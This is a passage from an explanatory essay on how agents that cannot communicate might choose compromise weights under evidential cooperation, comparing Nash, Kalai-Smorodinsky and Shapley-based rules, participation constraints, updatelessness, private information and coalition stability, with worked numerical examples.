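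For A and B, the product that the Nash bargaining solution maximises is

(u_A − 3) × (u_B − 1)

Multiplying either utility function by a positive constant multiplies every product by the same constant, so the best outcome doesn't change. Maximizing the product also favors balanced gains, because a gain near zero for one party pulls the product toward zero even if the other party gains a lot.

| Rule | Ratio of A's weight to B's | A gets | B gets |
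|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | | 3 | 1 |
| Range normalisation | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Variance normalisation (all splits equally likely) | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.80 | 3.50 | 1.94 |
| Nash | 1.82 | 3.51 | 1.92 |
| Equal gains | 2.22 | 3.65 | 1.65 |

If the gains are instead proportional to resources, as Oesterheld also suggests, A gets 3.85 and B gets 1.09. The ratio of their weights is 3.52, not far below the upper limit of 3.87.

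The bargaining rules meet the constraint because they start from the fallback and choose among improvements on it, so errors about the fallback can distort their results. If A wrongly believed that B could get 1.5 on its own, the Nash solution would give B 2.12 instead of 1.92. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any rule that picks efficient outcomes is vulnerable to lying unless it lets one party dictate the result.

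### Why Nash weights are inversely proportional to gains

Let x be the Nash solution and let gᵢ be party i's gain over its fallback. Since the set of achievable outcomes is convex, the parties could move a tiny fraction ε of the way from x to any other achievable outcome y. Party i's gain would then change by ε(yᵢ − xᵢ), a proportional change of ε(yᵢ − xᵢ)/gᵢ.

For tiny changes, the proportional change in a product is the sum of the proportional changes in its factors. The product of gains is already as large as possible at x, so this sum can't be positive:

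(y₁ − x₁)/g₁ + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/gₙ ≤ 0

It follows that no outcome has a higher value of

u₁/g₁ + u₂/g₂ + … + uₙ/gₙ

than x does. The compromise weights that select the Nash solution are therefore 1/g₁, 1/g₂ and so on. A gains 0.507 and B gains 0.924, so the ratio of A's weight to B's is 0.924/0.507, or 1.82.

With these weights, every party's weighted gain is 1. Conversely, if an outcome maximises a weighted sum with positive weights and all the weighted gains are equal and positive, it is the Nash solution. This is because no other outcome has a larger total of weighted gains, and numbers with a given total have the largest product when they are all equal.

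One can also build unequal bargaining power into the rule by raising each party's gain to a power αᵢ before multiplying. The weights are then proportional to αᵢ/gᵢ. If A's exponent is nine times B's, to match their resources, A's weight is exactly three times B's. A gets 3.79 and B gets 1.26, so each is 26% better off than at the fallback.

The Nash rule with bargaining powers αᵢ can be used to justify any efficient outcome in which everyone gains, if the powers are chosen to fit. For an outcome with weights λᵢ and gains gᵢ, setting αᵢ = λᵢgᵢ is enough. The rule therefore narrows the choice of weights only if there is an independent way to determine bargaining power, or a reason to treat the parties as equally powerful.

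In the cake game, the equal-gains and Nash rules select the same weights, (2, 1, 4), at which both flavours are tied, but they divide the cake differently. The equal-gains rule gives the three players 4.57, 4.57 and 2.57, which is 1.57 more than each gets alone. The Nash rule gives them 4.83, 6.67 and 1.92. Players who agree only on the weights still don't know which division to carry out.

### Scaling from the fallback

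A natural way to repair range normalisation is to measure utility from the fallback. This rule rescales each party's utility to be 0 at the fallback and 1 at the party's best outcome in which nobody falls below their fallback, then maximises the sum. Kalai-Smorodinsky uses the same scale but makes the rescaled utilities equal instead of maximising their sum. For A and B, the weights are in the ratio 1.65/0.87, or 1.89, and the parties get 3.53 and 1.87.

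With two parties, this repair always produces admissible weights. Suppose it didn't. Then every outcome with the highest sum would leave one party below its fallback. Take one of these outcomes, and say B is the party below its fallback, with −ℓ for some positive ℓ. The best acceptable outcome for A gives A 1 and B at least 0, so its sum is at least 1. The outcome we chose has a higher sum, so it must give A more than 1 + ℓ.

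Now mix the harmful outcome with the best acceptable outcome for B, which gives B 1 and A at least 0. Choose the harmful outcome with probability 1/(1 + ℓ) and the other with probability ℓ/(1 + ℓ). B's expected utility is

−ℓ/(1 + ℓ) + ℓ/(1 + ℓ) = 0

and A's is more than (1 + ℓ)/(1 + ℓ), or 1. This mixture leaves B at its fallback and gives A more than 1. But 1 was supposed to be the most A could get without pushing anyone below their fallback, so the assumption must be false. The same argument protects A. The best a harmful outcome can do is to tie with an acceptable one, and the weights are still admissible in that case.

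With three parties, the repair can fail. Suppose that the fallback is (0, 0, 0) and that the parties can reach it, the following outcomes, or any mixture of them:

| Outcome | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour party 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Favour party 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Favour party 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Favour parties 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Each party's best acceptable outcome is already worth 1, so no rescaling is needed. The sum is highest when parties 1 and 2 both get 1, but party 3 then loses half a unit.

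The two-party proof doesn't extend to three parties because two winners now share the gains. Mixing the harmful outcome with party 3's favourite, two to one, gives (0.67, 0.67, 0). This is acceptable to everyone, and neither winner gets more than 1, so there is no contradiction.

Weights in the ratio 3:3:4 do meet the participation constraint here. They correspond to the Nash solution, which mixes the same two outcomes in different proportions and gives the parties 0.44, 0.44 and 0.33. If parties 1 and 2 have equal weights, any smaller relative weight on party 3 leaves it below its fallback, and any larger one gives it everything.

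Treutlein suspects that any method that doesn't pick a point on the Pareto frontier directly may have problems, though he hasn't investigated this in detail. The repair supports his suspicion for three or more parties, even though it takes the fallback into account. He sets aside a solution Armstrong proposed in 2013 because it can also leave a party below its fallback.

### Finding weights and payoffs together

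A rule can also start with a guess at the weights, find the division that would be fair given those weights, and revise the guess if the parties can't achieve that division. Lloyd Shapley proposed such a rule in 1969, and it is now known as the transfer value. To find the fair division, one multiplies each party's utility by its weight and pretends that the parties could transfer the result between them like money. If the fair division needs no such transfers, the parties can actually achieve it, and the weights are acceptable.

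Suppose we guess equal weights. The highest achievable total utility is then 5.66, with A and B getting 2.83 each. The fallback total is 4, so the gain is 1.66. A fair division with money would split that gain equally, leaving A with 3.83 and B with 1.83. B would have to transfer 1 unit of utility to A to reach that division. Such a transfer isn't possible, so A's weight is too low.

A ratio of 3 errs in the other direction. A gets 3.79 and B gets 1.26, but an equal split of the weighted gains would leave A with 3.44 and B with 2.32, so A would have to make a transfer to B. Only a ratio of 1.82 requires no transfer. The outcome at that ratio must be the Nash solution, because it maximises a weighted sum and gives both parties equal weighted gains.

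With more parties, Shapley replaced the equal split with what is now called the Shapley value. A party's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises a group's total when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. If a party and a group can always achieve at least as much together as they could separately, each party gets at least what it could achieve alone. The transfer value therefore meets the participation constraint for every party with a positive weight, as long as what a party could achieve alone is the right fallback.

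Each of the three agents in a circle can use its unit to produce 1 for itself or 2 for the next agent. With equal weights, an agent can achieve 1 alone, a pair 3 and all three 6. The agents are in identical positions, so each has a Shapley value of 2. Each gets exactly 2 when all three help the next agent, without any transfers, so equal weights pass the test.

The rule can also do without a given fallback, by using the contest behind the CoCo value. That value comes from splitting each party's payoff into a shared part and a contested part:

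u_A = (u_A + u_B)/2 + (u_A − u_B)/2

u_B = (u_A + u_B)/2 − (u_A − u_B)/2

The parties maximise the shared part together, and the result of the contest over u_A − u_B determines who pays whom.

When the parties have no money, one can look for weights at which this division also needs no transfers. Harsanyi had reached a closely related solution in 1963, for any number of parties. If A and B can't harm each other, each does best in the contest by spending everything on its own goals, so the contest ends at the selfish fallback and the method gives the Nash weights of 1.82.

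If the parties can use their resources to undo each other's goals, the contest also involves harm, and the method leads to the same threats and bargain as Nash's threat game, with a weight ratio of 1.73.

Finding the weights and payoffs together therefore doesn't guarantee that everyone does better than under the selfish fallback. The result meets the participation constraint only when the contest is taken as the fallback. The ROSE value also finds weights and payoffs together, but it removes part of this effect.

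### The Nash solution as a focal point

Since A and B can't negotiate, Treutlein looks for a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. He thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate. He expects similar agents to look for simple rules with plausible axioms, and so to be more likely to think of solutions that economists have already found. He admits that he is judging what is psychologically plausible and has no game-theoretic analysis to support this.

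The Nash solution is the only one that is efficient, doesn't depend on the units of utility, treats the parties symmetrically and satisfies multilateral stability, an axiom from Terje Lensberg that Treutlein finds especially appealing. The axiom requires that if some parties' payoffs stay fixed while the rest renegotiate, the outcome doesn't change. The Nash solution satisfies it because it maximises the product of the parties' gains, and once some gains are fixed, maximising the whole product is the same as maximising the product of the others.

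Nash's original axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is easier to dispute. It requires the solution to stay the same if outcomes that the parties didn't choose become unavailable. Suppose A could no longer get more than 3.51. The Nash solution wouldn't change, although A would have lost the outcomes it liked best. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give A 3.36 instead of 3.50. Supporters of Kalai-Smorodinsky consider this fairer, because they think a party with better options should do better in the bargain.

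Treutlein disagrees with this idea of fairness. He thinks that splitting gains equally makes sense when there is a common currency, but not for arbitrary utility functions. He also objects to how Kalai-Smorodinsky treats parties who share the same values. In his example, players 1 and 2 have the same utility function, player 3 has a different one, and there is one unit of surplus to divide between the two goals. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each goal half. The Nash solution counts the gain of players 1 and 2 twice in the product, so their goal gets two thirds and player 3's gets one third. (Treutlein gives player 3's final utility as about 2.3, but it should be 1.3, since player 3 starts with 1.)

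Whether this favours the Nash solution depends on how one counts the parties. If a thousand agents shared the first goal and each counted as a party, that goal would get all but about a thousandth of the surplus. Agents would then have to agree on both the rule and how many others hold each set of values.

Models of actual bargaining provide further support. In Ariel Rubinstein's model, two players take turns making offers, and after each refusal there is a probability p that the talks collapse, which leaves both at the fallback. Suppose A's offers would yield gains of a for A and b for B, and B's offers would yield a′ and b′. Each player offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless, so b = (1 − p)b′ and a′ = (1 − p)a. It follows that

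ab = a(1 − p)b′ = a′b′

The two offers always have the same product of gains. As p gets smaller, they converge on the point with the largest product. Agents in distant regions make no offers and face no risk of a collapse, so the model applies to them only if acausal bargaining resembles ordinary bargaining, as Treutlein hopes it does.

Treutlein also reports that Google Scholar searches consistently find more than ten times as many papers for the Nash solution as for Kalai-Smorodinsky. He concedes that this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. Nash's fame would not influence an alien civilisation, but Treutlein still thinks it reasonable to expect that a rule as simple as maximising the product of the gains would be discovered first in many places.

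A and B may not need such a precise focal point. Suppose A uses the Nash weights and B uses the equal-gains weights. A then gets 3.54 and B gets 1.85, so both still gain, and almost nothing is wasted. A's choice matters much more than B's, because A controls nine tenths of the resources. If A used equal weights while B used the Nash weights, A would get just under 3, slightly less than it would get on its own.

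## Must a party gain before or after it learns its own situation?

In the examples so far, the parties know everyone's resources and returns when they choose the weights, so each can work out whether it will gain. If they choose before they know this, they can compare only expected outcomes, and a compromise that looked good to everyone may leave one of them worse off than its fallback. A participation constraint therefore has to specify when a party compares the compromise with its fallback.

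### The remote-controlled cake maker

Oesterheld illustrates the problem with two agents and a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite preference. On day one, neither knows which flavour the machine makes. On day two they find out, and each gets two buttons but can press only one. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake than the first, but to the other agent. The agents can't communicate, but they think alike.

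Suppose both flavours are equally likely, and an agent can press a button to send either 1 cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other agent. A cake is worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other agent. Without a compromise, each agent keeps its cake and gets 2 or 1, depending on the flavour, so on day one each expects 1.5.

The situation on day one is symmetric, so equal weights are a natural choice. With equal weights, all the cake goes to whoever prefers its flavour. If the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 sends 1.2 cakes to agent 2, who also keeps 1. Agent 2 then gets a utility of 4.4 and agent 1 gets nothing.

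Once agent 1 learns that the machine makes vanilla, equal weights look much worse to it. Oesterheld suggests that doubling agent 1's weight might now seem more natural, and notes that variance normalisation would do this. Each agent would then send its cake to the other, and both would gain.

| | Agent 1 gets, if vanilla | Agent 2 gets, if vanilla | Each expects on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
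| Weights reset on day two | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights fixed on day one | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Resetting the weights lowers each agent's expected payoff by 0.4. The agents could avoid a little of this loss. If agent 2 kept its vanilla cake one time in six, agent 1 would get exactly 1 and agent 2 would get 2.73. With the same arrangement for strawberry, each would expect 1.87 on day one. No compromise that protects both agents on day two can do better, so protecting them lowers each agent's expected payoff by at least 0.33.

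The two constraints also lead to different weights. On day one, both agents gain if the ratio of agent 1's weight to agent 2's is fixed anywhere from 0.6 to 1.67. On day two, the ratio must be between 1.67 and 2.4 if the machine makes vanilla, and between 0.42 and 0.6 if it makes strawberry. No single ratio works for both flavours, so agents who must gain on day two have to let the weights depend on what they learn. Using different weights for different flavours is wasteful for the same reason as Alice and Bob using different weights from each other.

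### Updateless weights

Oesterheld concludes that both agents should commit on day one to equal weights, even though each has a 50% chance of losing. An updateless agent doesn't need to commit explicitly, because it always follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation. If agent 1 is updateless, it sends its cake to agent 2 on day two and gets nothing back.

If agent 1 updates on the news, it has no such reason to give. It knows that the machine makes vanilla, and that if agent 2 also uses equal weights, it will keep its own cake.

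Oesterheld doubts that the weights would shift much in practice once agents have taken a few basic facts into account. Weights that are bad for an agent's goals in its own region may be good for them elsewhere. Suppose there are many pairs like agents 1 and 2, half of them with strawberry machines, and each agent cares about all the cake that agents like it receive. An agent 1 with a vanilla machine loses 1 by giving its cake away. But if this is conclusive evidence that every agent 2 with a strawberry machine gives its cakes away too, then for each cake that agents like agent 1 give up, they receive 1.2 strawberry cakes, worth 2.4. Agent 1 can therefore expect to gain even after learning its machine's flavour, without being updateless.

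Some agents could, however, learn from news about the universe as a whole that they lose from the compromise. If a share s of all machines make strawberry, agents like agent 1 get an average of 4.4s per machine with equal weights and 1 + s without a compromise, so they lose if s is below about 29%. Oesterheld thinks they are unlikely to find this out, because they would need broad and reliable knowledge of regions they can't observe. He considers any information that would significantly shift the weights potentially harmful, and would want agents to become updateless before they come across it.

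Treutlein replies that even updateless agents have prior beliefs and must expect to gain from a trade given those beliefs. In the cake example, if agent 1 already thinks on day one that the chance of strawberry is below 29%, it has no reason to accept equal weights. The participation constraint therefore still applies to updateless agents, but at an earlier time.

It is unclear how early to judge whether a party gains. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Lukas Gloor considers two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had made a deal before knowing who would be hungrier, both would have expected to gain more from a rule that gives the hungrier brother a larger share than from an equal split, even though an equal split seems fair. This argument requires a time when neither brother knows whether he will be the hungrier one.

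Gloor doubts that there is a time in ECL before people know their own situation, because even those who have thought little about the subject have a rough idea of whether their values would do well. Someone who commits to being updateless because they expect to win can't take this as evidence that those who expect to lose will commit too. One could use the beliefs people held before any reasoning about which values are easy to benefit, but Gloor admits that he doesn't understand how this would work. He also doubts that people who turn out to lose would follow through. He tentatively suggests committing now to honouring whatever past commitments turn out, on reflection, to have been rational.

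### Merging utilities before the games are known

Armstrong (2013), in *Gains from trade*, also accepts losses in individual cases for a higher expectation. He proposes that when two agents meet, especially if they expect to meet again in circumstances they can't predict, they should merge their utility functions. They set each function to 0 at the fallback and to 1 at the outcome its owner would choose if it controlled all of the other's decisions. Both agents then maximise the sum.

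This scale takes account of power. In Armstrong's example, a republic spans a galaxy and a slug may own one leaf. The republic would gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, so the rule multiplies the republic's utilities by a huge number. The slug would gain a galaxy from controlling the republic, so the rule divides the slug's utilities by a huge number. In the case of A, with 9 units, and B, with 1, control over the other's resources would raise A's utility from 3 to 4 and B's from 1 to 4, so A's weight is three times B's, and both gain.

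In other games, the rule leaves one party below its fallback. Armstrong expects such cases to be rare and thinks agents should accept them. For example, the outcome with the highest sum might give one party ½ and the other −¼ on this scale. A party that knows nothing about its future partners is as likely to get ½ as −¼, so it expects an average of ⅛ from such games. If agents insisted on gaining every time, and no other outcome was better for both than the fallback, they would get 0.

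Readers of the post questioned whether agents are ever this ignorant. Wei Dai pointed out that if Alice and Carol both have linear utility and Alice owns slightly more than Carol, the rule gives everything to Alice. In another comment, Alice thinks she is equally likely to meet Carol, who now has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing. If Alice has 1 unit, Carol 1.01 and Dave 0.01, Alice either loses everything or gains 0.01, so she expects to end up with about half of what she started with. The rule could also give her a reason to turn down an offer that would enrich both her and Carol, if it would leave Carol slightly richer than her.

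Armstrong answered that he had assumed maximum uncertainty about whom one might meet, and that agents who know more can look for the rule that suits them best. This is a large concession, because most agents know something about how they compare with their likely partners.

Treutlein points out that the Nash bargaining solution can also take uncertainty into account if the parties apply it once to their expected utilities across all the games they might face, instead of to each game separately. In the cake example, the Nash solution on day one gives the agents equal weights and an expected utility of 2.2 each. If they wait and apply it on day two, it doubles the weight of the agent who dislikes the flavour, and each agent's expected utility, as judged on day one, is only 1.8. Armstrong's rule produces the same weights as the Nash solution on both days, so in this example the agents expect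 more if they choose early, whichever rule they use.

### Private information

On day two, both agents learn the same thing, but economists have mostly studied cases where each party learns something the others don't. In 1983, Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson distinguished three times at which one can evaluate an arrangement: before anyone has private information (ex ante), when each party knows only its own (interim), and when everyone knows everything (ex post).

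An ex ante participation constraint requires a party to gain on average over the situations it might be in. An interim constraint requires it to gain in each situation. A party with ten possible situations therefore faces either one ex ante constraint or ten interim ones. Any arrangement that meets all the interim constraints also meets the ex ante one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

The timing also determines how many weights there are. An ex ante efficient arrangement maximises a weighted sum with one weight per party, and each party's possible situations count in proportion to their probabilities. An interim efficient arrangement can use a different weight for each situation a party might be in, as if the strawberry lover with a vanilla machine and the strawberry lover with a strawberry machine were separate parties.

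When parties have private information, interim constraints can make full efficiency impossible. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for the good. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no voluntary arrangement without outside money can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more. The seller has a reason to overstate its value, the buyer has a reason to understate its own, and paying both to be honest would cost more than the trade produces.

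Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, study a more general version in which an imaginary designer maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected payoffs. Once each party knows its own value, it must have a reason to be honest about it and must expect to do at least as well as its fallback. They find that full efficiency requires equal weights when the parties' ranges of possible values overlap.

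Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Trading whenever the buyer values the good more would produce an average gain of 0.167. With equal weights, the designer does best by having the parties trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher, which produces 0.141. If the seller has all the weight, it names a price halfway between its own value and 1. A seller who values the good at 0.4 then asks for 0.7, so a buyer who values it at 0.6 refuses, and the average gain falls to 0.125. If the parties could bind themselves before learning their values, they could achieve the full 0.167.

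Weights therefore affect the size of the gains as well as their division, though not always. Loertscher and Marx show that if one party's lowest possible value is far enough above the other's highest, trade is efficient with any weights. And if the parties initially share ownership of the good, equal weights often allow full efficiency even when their ranges of possible values overlap.

Distant agents neither report their values nor make payments, so these results don't apply to them directly. But they have private information about their own opportunities, and they can be tempted to interpret it in their own favour. Gloor calls this "superrationalizing", or following a different rule from the one you think you are following. For example, people with popular values may decide that a crude version of the compromise is good enough because it favours those values. Similar agents with unpopular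 values will probably depart from the rule too, but in a different direction.

### Partners of unknown types

Treutlein uses interim expected utilities in his model, because he wants to allow for agents with different beliefs. Each agent has a type, which specifies its values and its options, and it knows its own type but not the others'. If there are n agents and utilities are additively separable, an agent of type t expects

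U_t(α) = u_tt(α_t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) u_t′t(α_t′)

Here α_t′ is what agents of type t′ do, u_t′t is what this is worth to type t, and p(t′|t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any other agent having type t′. The sum runs over all types, including t itself.

Let α be the compromise and β the fallback. Type t does at least as well under the compromise if U_t(α) is at least U_t(β). When n is very large, what the agent does in its own region makes almost no difference to the total, so we can drop the first term and divide the rest by n − 1. Moving the terms for the agent's own type to the right gives

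Σ p(t′|t) [u_t′t(α_t′) − u_t′t(β_t′)] ≥ p(t|t) [u_tt(β_t) − u_tt(α_t)]

where the sum now leaves out t. The left side is what type t expects to gain because other types cooperate. The right side is what it expects to lose because other agents of its own type also compromise. (Treutlein's summary prints the left side with the opposite sign, but a corollary later in the paper has the signs right.)

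For example, suppose there are two types, every agent has one unit with square-root returns, and the compromise is to spend half on each type's goals. Each agent then produces 0.71 for each type instead of 1 for its own. If an agent thinks 40% of the others have the other type, it expects to gain 0.4 × 0.71, or 0.28, and lose 0.6 × 0.29, or 0.18. If it thinks only 25% do, it expects to gain 0.18 and lose 0.22, so this compromise fails the participation constraint.

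A rare type is in much the same position as a party with few resources. In one of Treutlein's examples, three quarters of all agents are expected to be of type 1 and one quarter of type 2, and an agent's own type tells it nothing about the others. The fallbacks are 0.75 and 0.25, in the same proportion as those of A and B. Treutlein sets each type's bargaining power equal to its prior probability, as Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972. The Nash solution then gives 0.92 to type 1 and 0.39 to type 2. With bargaining power set this way, splitting a type into two identical types doesn't change the result.

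### The double decrease

If agents take their own existence as evidence that agents like them are common, each type thinks the other is rarer than itself. The gains from trade then shrink quickly, as they do when the correlation between partners weakens. Armstrong called this the "double decrease".

Treutlein calculates how the gains from the Nash solution depend on this belief in a symmetric case with two types. Let p be the probability that an agent assigns to another agent sharing its type, and q = 1 − p the probability of the other type. With square-root returns, each agent spends a share q²/(p² + q²) of its resources on the other type's goals, and the proportional gain over the fallback is

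√(p² + q²)/p − 1

When q is small, this is roughly q²/2, so halving q cuts the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, where r units of resources produce log r. The table gives the gain over the fallback in each case, calculated from his formulas.

| Belief in the other type (q) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, 100 units | Logarithmic, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
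| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.3% |

With a billion units and logarithmic returns, the gain is nearly proportional to q when q is small. An agent that gives away a tenth of its resources loses only about 0.5% of the utility it can produce for itself, while its partner gets 89% of what the whole amount would have produced. Agents therefore don't have to give up much, even for partners they consider unlikely. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which securing the gains from cooperation matters far more to each party than increasing its share of them. The percentages depend on where utility is set to zero, which here is at a single unit of resources.

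Whether a double decrease occurs depends on when the agents make their agreement. A later post in the *Acausal trade* series compares three kinds of agents, each of which may or may not exist. "Waiting souls" negotiate before the universe begins and care about their goals whether or not they come to exist. "Existing souls" count a party's utility only if that party exists. "Advantage only" traders look at who else is, or might be, in the network, and join if they gain.

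Suppose two possible agents would each have one unit and square-root returns, and each has a 10% chance of existing, independently of the other. Waiting souls would agree that whoever exists should split its unit evenly between the two goals. Each goal then gets an expected 0.14 instead of 0.10, a gain of 41%. This percentage would be the same for any probability of existing, so there is no double decrease.

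An existing soul already knows that it exists, but thinks the other has only a 10% chance of existing. It weights the other's utility a tenth as much as its own and spends about 1% of its unit on the other's goals. If the other does the same, each expects to gain just 0.5%.

An agent might agree to the even split before knowing whether it exists, then learn that it does. It now expects 0.71 from its own unit and 0.07 from the other agent's, a total of 0.78, compared with 1 if it keeps everything. An advantage-only trader would therefore refuse. In this example, it would accept the even split only if the other agent's chance of existing were above 41%. The title of another of Armstrong's posts calls this problem "selling non-existence insurance too late".

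Advantage-only traders impose the participation constraint after learning who they are, and they treat no trade as the fallback. Armstrong expects them to make the double decrease worse, because some agents who would have accepted a loss now leave. An even split depends most on their support when existence is unlikely, but they won't support it then.

### When the parties have different beliefs

Treutlein assumes that all agents would have had the same beliefs before learning their types, and warns that his analysis may not hold if they wouldn't. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) examines two parties who disagree about how the world works. They build a machine that will act for both of them and make observations as it acts. They know each other's beliefs and no longer expect to change each other's minds.

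Critch shows that every policy that is Pareto optimal, with each party judging by its own beliefs, maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, where E₁ and E₂ are expectations under the two parties' beliefs. The weights in this sum never change. But when the machine observes something, the priority that it gives each party from then on is the party's original weight times the probability that the party had assigned to the observation. Priority shifts towards whoever predicted better.

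The shifts compound. If one party assigns a probability of 60% to each of ten observations and the other assigns 50%, the ratio of their priorities changes by a factor of 1.2 each time, or about 6 overall. If the two always assign the same probabilities, their priorities stay fixed, and the machine maximises an ordinary weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. In the cake example, both agents think the flavours are equally likely, so the day-one weights still apply on day two.

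Now suppose that agent 1 is 80% confident that the machine makes vanilla and agent 2 is 80% confident that it makes strawberry, so each expects the flavour it likes less. With fixed equal weights, each gets all the cake only if its favourite flavour appears, which it considers unlikely. Each expects 0.88, less than the 1.2 it expects without a compromise.

If priorities shift and the cake turns out to be vanilla, agent 1's priority becomes four times agent 2's. Agent 1 then gets the whole cake, which is worth 2.2 to it. Agent 2 would get the whole cake if it were strawberry. Each agent now expects 1.76. They have in effect bet on the flavour, and each thinks it will probably win.

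The two participation constraints conflict more sharply here. Both agents want to join on day one, but if the machine makes vanilla, agent 2 gets nothing, when it could have had two by keeping its own cake. Critch's parties can build a machine that holds them to the bet, but distant agents would have to hold themselves to it and know what the others believed before the evidence came in.

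## What if some parties do better by compromising among themselves?

When there are three or more parties, one that gains from a compromise with everyone may gain even more from a compromise with only some of them. With two parties, this can't happen, because a party that refuses the compromise goes without one. Suppose a compromise among three parties gives two of them 4.33 each, when each would get 3 alone. If those two could get 5 each by leaving out the third, both have a reason to do so.

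Treutlein argues that this would make ECL even harder to put into practice. Agents who can't communicate would have to work out who will compromise with whom, as well as which weights to use.

### The core

A group can improve on an outcome if its members can each get more by cooperating only among themselves. The core is the set of achievable outcomes that no group can improve on, which makes them stable.

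A single party counts as a group, so every stable outcome meets the participation constraints. All the parties together also count as a group, so no other outcome can be better for everyone. With two parties there are no other groups, so when A has 9 units and B has 1, every ratio of weights from 1.13 to 3.87 leads to a stable outcome. With three parties, any of the three pairs might also break away.

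What a group can get on its own depends on how outsiders respond. Treutlein considers three possibilities:

- Outsiders do whatever is worst for the group, including deliberate harm.
- Outsiders pursue only their own goals, as in the selfish fallback.
- Outsiders make efficient compromises of their own, and these happen to be the ones that help the group least.

If a group expects a worse response, it has less to gain from breaking away, so more outcomes are stable. The core is largest under the first assumption, but it then relies on threats, which Treutlein would rather leave out.

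### A partner with little to offer

In Treutlein's first example, each of three players chooses an action that contributes something to each player's utility. Each cell lists an action's contributions to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Selfish | Helps players 1 and 2 | Helps all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
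| **Player 3** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | none |

In the selfish fallback, each player gets 3. In the Nash bargaining solution, players 1 and 2 help all three players two thirds of the time and only each other the rest of the time, while player 3 is selfish. Players 1 and 2 then get 4.33 each and player 3 gets 5.67, so everyone gains. But if players 1 and 2 always help only each other, they get 5 each.

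Player 3 gets exactly 3 in every stable outcome. It won't accept less, because it can get 3 alone. It can get more only if player 1 or 2 helps all three players at least some of the time. Each time one of them does this instead of helping only players 1 and 2, player 3 gains 2 and players 1 and 2 lose half a unit each. Player 3 could make up for their loss by helping them, but it would then lose 3, more than the 2 it gained. So if player 3 ends up with more than 3, players 1 and 2 can always do better by compromising between themselves.

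The stable outcomes include (5, 5, 3) and more lopsided ones, such as (5.4, 3, 3). None of them gives all three players a gain. If a party will join only for a strict gain, no stable compromise will attract all three. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in effect a compromise between players 1 and 2, with player 3 doing what it would have done anyway.

The next table shows how the weights matter. Players 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1.

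| Weight on player 3 | Outcome | Meets every participation constraint? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | (5.5, 5.5, 0) | No | No |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | (5, 5, 3) | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly 1/2 | Anything from (5, 5, 3) to (4, 4, 7) | Yes | Only (5, 5, 3) |
| Above 1/2 | (4, 4, 7) | Yes | No |

The participation constraint puts no upper limit on player 3's weight, but stability requires it to be at most 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the weighted sum is the same whether or not players 1 and 2 help player 3. The Nash solution is one of the tied outcomes, so these weights can select either a stable outcome or an unstable one.

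Other bargaining rules have the same problem. Treutlein's version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives (4.5, 4.5, 5), with the largest gain going to the player who contributes least. Equal gains would give each player 4.6. Players 1 and 2 can do better than either allocation by leaving player 3 out.

Shapley's transfer value does better here. When the weight on player 3 is between 1/3 and 1/2, player 3 adds to any group only what it could achieve alone. Its Shapley value is that amount, so the rule selects (5, 5, 3). In other games, however, the Shapley value can lie outside the core.

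Treutlein considers stability part of fairness because it prevents a party from gaining a lot while contributing little. A compromise can be stable without every pair of parties helping each other. If three agents in a circle each help the next, no pair can do better on its own, because one of the two would get no help without the third agent.

### When two parties' cooperation hurts a third

Player 3 loses nothing in the first example if the others leave it out. In Treutlein's second example, it loses a great deal.

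| | Selfish | Pursues a goal shared by players 1 and 2 | Helps all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |

Player 3 can only produce 5 for itself. It also benefits when players 1 and 2 pursue their separate goals, so the selfish fallback is (5, 5, 15).

If players 1 and 2 both help all three, the outcome is (6, 6, 17), which is better for everyone. This is also the Nash solution from the selfish fallback. With weights of 1 on players 1 and 2, any weight of at least 1/3 on player 3 can select it. But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by pursuing their shared goal, which leaves player 3 with 5.

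No outcome is stable if outsiders respond selfishly. Player 3 would then get 15 by leaving, so a stable outcome has to give it at least that much. Treutlein says players 1 and 2 must also get at least 8 each. This isn't quite right, because the pair couldn't improve on a division that gave one of them 8.5 and the other 6, but his conclusion holds. In any division the pair can't improve on, at least one of them always pursues the shared goal, which contributes nothing to player 3. Player 3 then gets at most 5 from the other member of the pair and 5 from itself, which is less than 15.

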